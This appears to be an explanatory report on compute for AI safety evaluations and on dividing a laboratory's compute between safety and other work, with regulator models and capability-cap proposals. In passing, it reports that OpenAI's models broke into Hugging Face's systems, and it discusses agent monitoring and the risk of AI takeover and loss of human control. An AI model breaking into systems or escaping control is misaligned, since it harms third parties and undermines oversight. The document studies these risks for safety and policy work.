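| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

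The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The other two benchmarks tested hacking. On the suite of narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so the study did not find their limit.

A low token budget can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in the length of hacking tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

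When an agent runs out of tokens, its score does not measure what the evaluation was meant to measure, however precise the score is. Optstop does not cause this problem, because it reduces the number of trials and not their length, and the tokens it saves could be used to make the remaining trials longer. An evaluation with 2,000 trials of 2.5 million tokens each uses 5 billion tokens. If optstop cut 73% of the trials, its average saving for pass/fail scores, each of the remaining 540 could use about 9 million tokens for the same total.

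### More trials, longer trials or better elicitation?

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Evaluators could make 25 short runs with the tokens needed for one long run. If every short run has an independent 5% chance of success on any task, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time, so the short runs are the better choice. But the 5% could also mean that in short runs the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In that case, 25 short runs per task would still solve only 5% of tasks, while one long run per task would solve 30%.

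Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
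| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On the last three benchmarks, ten short runs did worse than one long run until the total budget reached millions of tokens, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and some did worse.

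How runs end can help evaluators choose between longer runs, fresh attempts and better feedback. When the models received no feedback on their answers, 34% of TerminalBench runs used up all their tokens, which suggests that longer runs might help. On the other four benchmarks, at least 92% of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. More tokens are unlikely to help there, but a fresh attempt or better feedback might. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right.

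AISI also suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all runs divided by the number that succeed. This is high when runs are very short, falls as longer runs succeed more often, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who wants many successes. It may be too low to test whether a model can do something at all, since models solve some of the hardest tasks only with far more tokens. For that purpose, evaluators should keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. AISI is trying to define such "minimum informative budgets".

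Better elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools or training to draw out what a model can do, can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary trials. Kaur imagines a procedure that elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the procedure fails on a model once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that produces harm 0.1% of the time in a dangerous model and 0.05% in an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 harmless results to lower the odds as much.

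Evaluators should choose the procedure that best separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, which may not be the one that succeeds most often. For example, if an attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five independent failures lower the odds that a model is dangerous by less than a factor of eight.

For a dangerous capability, it usually makes sense to improve elicitation first, then lengthen the runs until results level off, and only then run hundreds of repetitions. Otherwise, 300 trials without a success may show only that a badly equipped agent fails. *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* similarly argues that a pass rate alone does not show how many more tasks the model could solve with further engineering. Reading transcripts can reveal a broken tool or an unclear instruction that no number of repetitions would fix. If the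 danger is an occasional harmful reply to ordinary users, the model needs no special help to produce it, and the money is better spent on more samples or importance sampling.

### Running cheap tests first

Coarse-to-fine testing starts with a quick, rough test of everything and saves detailed tests for the cases that need them. An early example came from work on HELM, a 2022 Stanford benchmark suite that tested 30 language models on 42 scenarios for roughly $100,000. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that 100 to 200 times less compute gave nearly the same ranking. Their method, Flash-HELM, ranks all the models roughly and then tests only the leading ones in detail.

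Studies of agents have not found savings on that scale. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight agent benchmarks and kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% while largely preserving the rankings. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable, especially for agents built with unfamiliar software around the model. A reduced benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank agents but not to determine whether any of them has crossed a danger threshold.

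*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger reduction: 40 chosen tasks preserved nearly the full ranking of 25 systems while using 17% of the runs. But careful selection may not always be necessary. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites evidence that choosing tasks at random is still hard to improve on, particularly for systems unlike those tested before.

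Ranking methods can discard tasks that matter for safety. In the teammate benchmark, at least 95% of the systems passed 28 of the tasks, and 26 of those tasks tested whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. These tasks barely affect the ranking, and Ndzomga's filter would remove all of them, but a failure on one could be the most important result in the evaluation.

Coarse-to-fine testing can still work for dangers if the quick first test rarely misses one. In Flash-HELM, mistakes about the weakest models matter little, because nobody needs their exact rank. But in a safety evaluation, a danger that the first test misses never gets the thorough test. Cutting the token budget is a risky way to save compute on the first test, because it hides whether the model can do the hardest tasks. Giving the model extra help, as HonestCyberEval does, is safer.

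Evaluators can check the first stage by running the full test on a random sample of the cases it cleared. If they check 20 and find no danger, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous cases among those cleared is still about 14%. For severe harms, evaluators may have to use the compute saved by the first stage to test a much larger sample.

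## Dividing a laboratory's compute between safety and other work

Saving compute on one evaluation helps safety only if the laboratory uses the freed compute for other safety work. The same chips can also train a stronger model or serve paying customers. The laboratory therefore has to either decide how much compute each category gets or rank all uses of compute together.

### What the published shares measure

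Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how the company divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. The research and development total excludes compute used to serve customers. If research and development used 70% of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would have used about 4% of all its compute.

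*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The estimate is also a poor measure of effort other than compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. The same report describes monitoring that flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers, whose time is not included in a compute share.

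In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI puts the overhead of its new safety monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models, as opposed to training them). For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers training by trial and error and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers all tool use by a stronger model called Astra. If the monitored work took 30 out of 100 units of compute, monitoring would add about 6 units. The overhead varies a lot between workloads, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. OpenAI's 20% is an ongoing overhead on using powerful models, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research and development, so the two figures do not show which company does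 more for safety.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI with human intentions. Because the pledge was based on 2023 compute, a laboratory whose capacity had since grown tenfold could keep it with 2% of its current capacity. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this work, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

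Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to raise spending on safety and ethical use to at least a third of AI research and development budgets. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no share for safety research.

### Why one ranking can starve safety work

A laboratory that ranks all its projects together and gives compute to those with the highest expected value per slot will probably undervalue safety work. It is likely to measure value by its own gains, and much of the benefit of safety work goes to other people.

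Suppose five safety projects are worth 50, 30, 20, 6 and 2 to society as a whole, but the laboratory gains only a tenth of each. It also has plenty of capability projects worth 10 each, and it gains all of that. With five slots, a ranking by the laboratory's own gain selects five capability projects, for a total of 50. The best choice for society is the first three safety projects and two capability projects, for a total of 120. (This ignores any harm from the capability projects, which would widen the gap.)

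If the compute shortage is permanent, safety projects valued below the cutoff for a slot will never run, however long they wait. Anthropic's share registration document, which Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

A laboratory suffers some of the harm from its own poor safety. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A tenth of compute may therefore be too little for work that prevents such incidents, though it could be too much for research that would mainly protect the public from a rival's model.

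Safety successes are hard to observe. A team that improves a training method can often show a higher benchmark score within days, while a team that prevents an accident may have no result to show. Managers who learn from results will therefore get better at judging capability projects but not safety projects.

Every team competing for compute has an incentive to overstate its chances of success. A team that exaggerates soon loses credibility if its results are easy to check, but if they are hard to check, managers may discount everyone's claims. Suppose a safety project and a capability project would be equally valuable to the laboratory if they succeeded, and their true chances are 0.6 and 0.5. Both teams report honestly, but the managers expect safety teams to exaggerate, so they cut the safety team's estimate by a third, to 0.4, and give the compute to the capability project. Without that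 discount, however, a less honest safety team could win compute it did not deserve.

### Paying for honest estimates

Statisticians and economists have worked out ways to reward honest reports. One is the penalty that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasters in 1950. A team that reports a chance *r* loses (1 − *r*)² points if the project succeeds and *r*² if it fails. If the true chance is *p*, the expected loss is

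*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. A team with a true chance of 0.3 expects to lose 0.21 points if it reports 0.3 and 0.46 if it reports 0.8. But a team may gladly lose a quarter of a point to get a slot, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the compute. The laboratory must also be able to tell whether the project succeeded, which is often the difficulty with safety work.

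Another method charges each team for what its project displaces. Suppose three teams use their budgets to bid for one slot, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the other bids are 7 and 4, a team whose project is worth 6 could win by bidding 10, but it would pay 7 and lose 1, so it does best to bid 6. In 1979, Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb extended this idea to divisions of a firm that share a resource.

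Charging teams for the work they displace removes their reason to exaggerate but does not correct the other bias. If the laboratory credits a safety team only with the laboratory's own gain, the team will honestly bid 5, 3 and 2 for the projects worth 50, 30 and 20, and lose to capability projects with bids of 10.

### Reserving a share for safety

When a share of compute is reserved for safety, safety projects compete only with one another. The laboratory or a regulator decides once how much safety as a whole should get, so nobody has to compare a monitor design with a training run each week. Within that share, the team can use the usual index and stopping rules.

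A reserved share can be too large. In the example, reserving all five slots gives a total of 108, which is 12 less than the best total, because the last two safety projects are worth less than the capability projects they displace. Reserving none falls 70 short of the best total. A laboratory unsure how many slots to reserve would therefore do better here to reserve too many than too few, though different numbers could reverse that.

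Some reserved capacity may sit idle, because more chips will not help a safety team that has too few people to design experiments. The laboratory can lend unused slots to other teams on condition that they return them at short notice, but this suits jobs that take hours better than training runs that take months. If the laboratory lends out the safety share every week, it has in effect stopped reserving compute for safety.

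Relabelling is harder to prevent because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can make the model both safer and more useful to customers. If a laboratory spends 6% of its research compute on safety and relabels existing work that uses another 10%, it can report 16% without starting a new project.

A laboratory could instead multiply the value of every safety project by a bonus factor. In the example, the correct factor is ten, and ranking the projects with it gives the best result. With a factor of three, the safety projects score 15, 9 and 6, so only one gets a slot and the total is 90. Under a bonus, the amount of safety work varies with the projects available, whereas a reserved share guarantees that amount regardless of their value.

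A laboratory can also give safety work priority in the queue for compute. When OpenAI had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems before they could resume, it moved safety and alignment work first. This protects safety work from delay during a temporary shortage, but it doesn't ensure that the laboratory proposes enough such work.

### Gan's model of three uses of compute

None of these arguments establishes how large the safety share should be or who should give up the compute. Gan studies both questions with a model of one laboratory and a regulator. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles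 every six months.

Capability grows with the square root of research compute. Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace to 71%, not 50%. The date of completion, *t* months from the start, satisfies

2^(*t*/12) = 1 + 1.83/√(*x*/*x*₀),

where *x* is the new research share and *x*₀ the original one. With half the share, the laboratory finishes after 22.1 months, a delay of only 4.1 months, because it has much more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

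The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slow. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If *s* is the safety share, knowledge grows at

½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)

times its original rate. Half of all learning thus needs no dedicated compute, and nearly tripling the share from 5% to 14.8% raises the rate of learning by just 36%. Adding up the monthly danger over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

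The regulator tries to minimise this probability within two limits. The first is a service budget, which caps how much customers may lose from giving up compute and from waiting longer for better models. In the main case, the budget is 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The second is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the risk that a rival could overtake the laboratory during a longer delay.

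The table shows the results when all the extra safety compute comes from customers and capability research keeps its 50%. Every plan below full speed uses the same service budget.

| Plan | Safety share | Customer share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
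| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%. The plan roughly halves the total danger *H* in both cases, from 0.29 to 0.15 when the probability at full speed is 25% and from 1.39 to 0.71 when it is 75%.

### Why early safety spending does more

The staged plans do better than the constant one because they devote a lot of compute to safety at the start. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against all later danger, and three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, since the laboratory has fewer chips then and each runs a weaker model. In the main case, whenever the regulator can adjust both shares, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls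 by at least 10% a month.

Waiting would be more attractive if better models made safety research more productive, but Gan calculates that productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period before it could reverse this result. The model assumes that knowledge gained on early models protects equally well against later ones and that the danger ends when the period does. It also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. This considerably favours early spending, because safety research gains nothing from waiting until the laboratory is larger.

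### Who should give up the compute

Taking compute from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the world exposed to each level for longer. If a laboratory starts from the constant plan in the table, a unit of compute taken from research reduces the danger, on balance, 25% more than one taken from customers.

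Slower research also finishes later, and how much customers lose from the delay depends on what happens to the research compute afterwards. If it can serve customers at once, their share of compute rises to 95%, so each month of delay postpones a large benefit. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45% and they lose much less from the delay. The table gives the reduction in *H* per unit of customer services lost.

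| Source of extra safety compute | All freed compute can serve customers | None of it can |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The funding threshold is the customer share after the finish at which taking extra safety compute from customers is as good as taking it from capability research. It is 63.5% in the main case. Above the threshold, the extra compute should come from customers, and below it from capability research.

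The threshold rises with the service budget, because customers lose more from each further cut as their remaining compute shrinks. At a budget of about 30%, the threshold reaches 95%, and research becomes the better source even if customers could use everything it frees. The threshold also rises when research starts with a larger share, because each cut then causes less delay. If research starts with more than 64% of compute, the compute should come from research no matter how much customers can use.

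Anthropic may already be past that point. According to its accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing its capability work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

Whether compute for safety should come from research or from customer services depends heavily on how quickly customers' gains from extra compute level off. The model assumes that the value of services is proportional to the square root of their quantity. Using a fourth root instead raises the threshold to 240%, so the compute should always come from research, while a power of three-quarters lowers it to 43%, so it should always come from customer services. For a small budget, the source of the compute matters less than the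 timing. In the main case, allowing the twelve-stage plan to cut research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than a further percentage point.

### Committing before anyone knows what works

A regulator might have to set the compute shares before learning how productive safety research is. Gan tests 13 versions of the model that differ in how safety research works and picks the constant shares with the smallest maximum regret. In each of the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, these shares come within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant shares for that version.

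The loss is small because the regulator would make nearly the same choice anyway. The harm to customers depends on how much compute they lose, not on what safety researchers discover with it, so the regulator can choose from the same plans in every version. Those with the lowest risk when safety research is productive also do well when it is not.

A regulator's ignorance does more harm when safety work also speeds up capability research. The work then finishes sooner, so customers lose fewer services, and a regulator who knew this would use the savings for more safety work. With an 11.5% budget and full use of the freed compute, not knowing about this effect can lead to a loss of 5.9 percentage points.

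These losses compare one constant plan with another. Keeping the share constant causes a larger loss, since the constant plan in the earlier table leaves the risk 6.7 points higher than the twelve-stage plan does. Shares with low regret can also leave the risk high. In one version, where danger continues after the finish, the chosen shares leave a 99% probability of catastrophe.

In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan compares fixed shares with a limit on the monthly danger. Under fixed shares, the productivity of safety research affects the risk but not when each capability arrives. Under a risk limit, it affects the arrival dates instead. In the paper's example, safety knowledge must halve the danger almost six times before the final model can meet the limit. With all compute on safety research, this takes 17 months at the assumed productivity and 34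 months at half of it, but the deadline allows only 30 months for the whole period. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator cannot be sure of meeting both the risk limit and the deadline.

### What the model takes as given

Most of the numbers in Gan's main case are assumptions or other people's judgements. The 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month lead over a rival come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example gives a 40% risk under stricter safety rules, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses to set the productivity of safety research. Gan assumes the shares of 50%, 5% and 45% and the tenfold improvements in research speed and service quality. The service budget is a policy setting.

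The assumed split may overstate safety's current share of research compute. It gives safety 5 of the 55 units that go to research, or about 9%, compared with Anthropic's 6%.

The fall from 75% to 51% therefore results from these inputs and is not a forecast. The advantage of early over constant spending is more robust because it follows from a general argument about timing, although that argument has assumptions too. The model also has only one laboratory, which obeys the regulator and cannot disguise capability research as safety work.

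### Verified disclosures and a cap on capability research

An outsider can't enforce any split between safety and other work without seeing how a laboratory uses its compute. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic regards compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal for pacing needs verified disclosures, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

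In November 2026 Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how such disclosures could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type and hours of chips used, who ran the job and, for research, the code and data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit and classifies each job as capability work or other work, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much compute is idle.
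3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The company would then move compute away from capability research. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with two example disclosures:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
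| Capability work, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the plan would mainly slow capability research. In the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on a more lasting solution. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

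Gan's formula gives a similar figure. Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% at the start of an 18-month period would delay the finish by about nine months. This is only weak support, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project.

The think tank IFP proposes encouraging companies to shift resources to customers or to safety work only once automated AI research has passed a specified risk threshold.

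Dean and Larsen expect companies under a cap to look for ways around it, such as using outside compute or classifying capability work as something else. They believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies do this. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap. They suggest making the disclosures in documents where false statements carry legal liability, such as financial reports.

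A cap on capability research avoids one weakness of a reserved safety share, because a company gains nothing by relabelling ordinary customer service as safety work. Enforcing the cap still requires separating capability research from everything else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but then the company could not use its remaining compute for safety. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they pay little attention to activities that use hardly any compute.

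Dean and Larsen are similarly strict and count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capability work as safety research, but it also puts some safety research under the cap. A company that can use only 15% of its compute for capability work would have a reason to drop safety projects that also make its models more capable.
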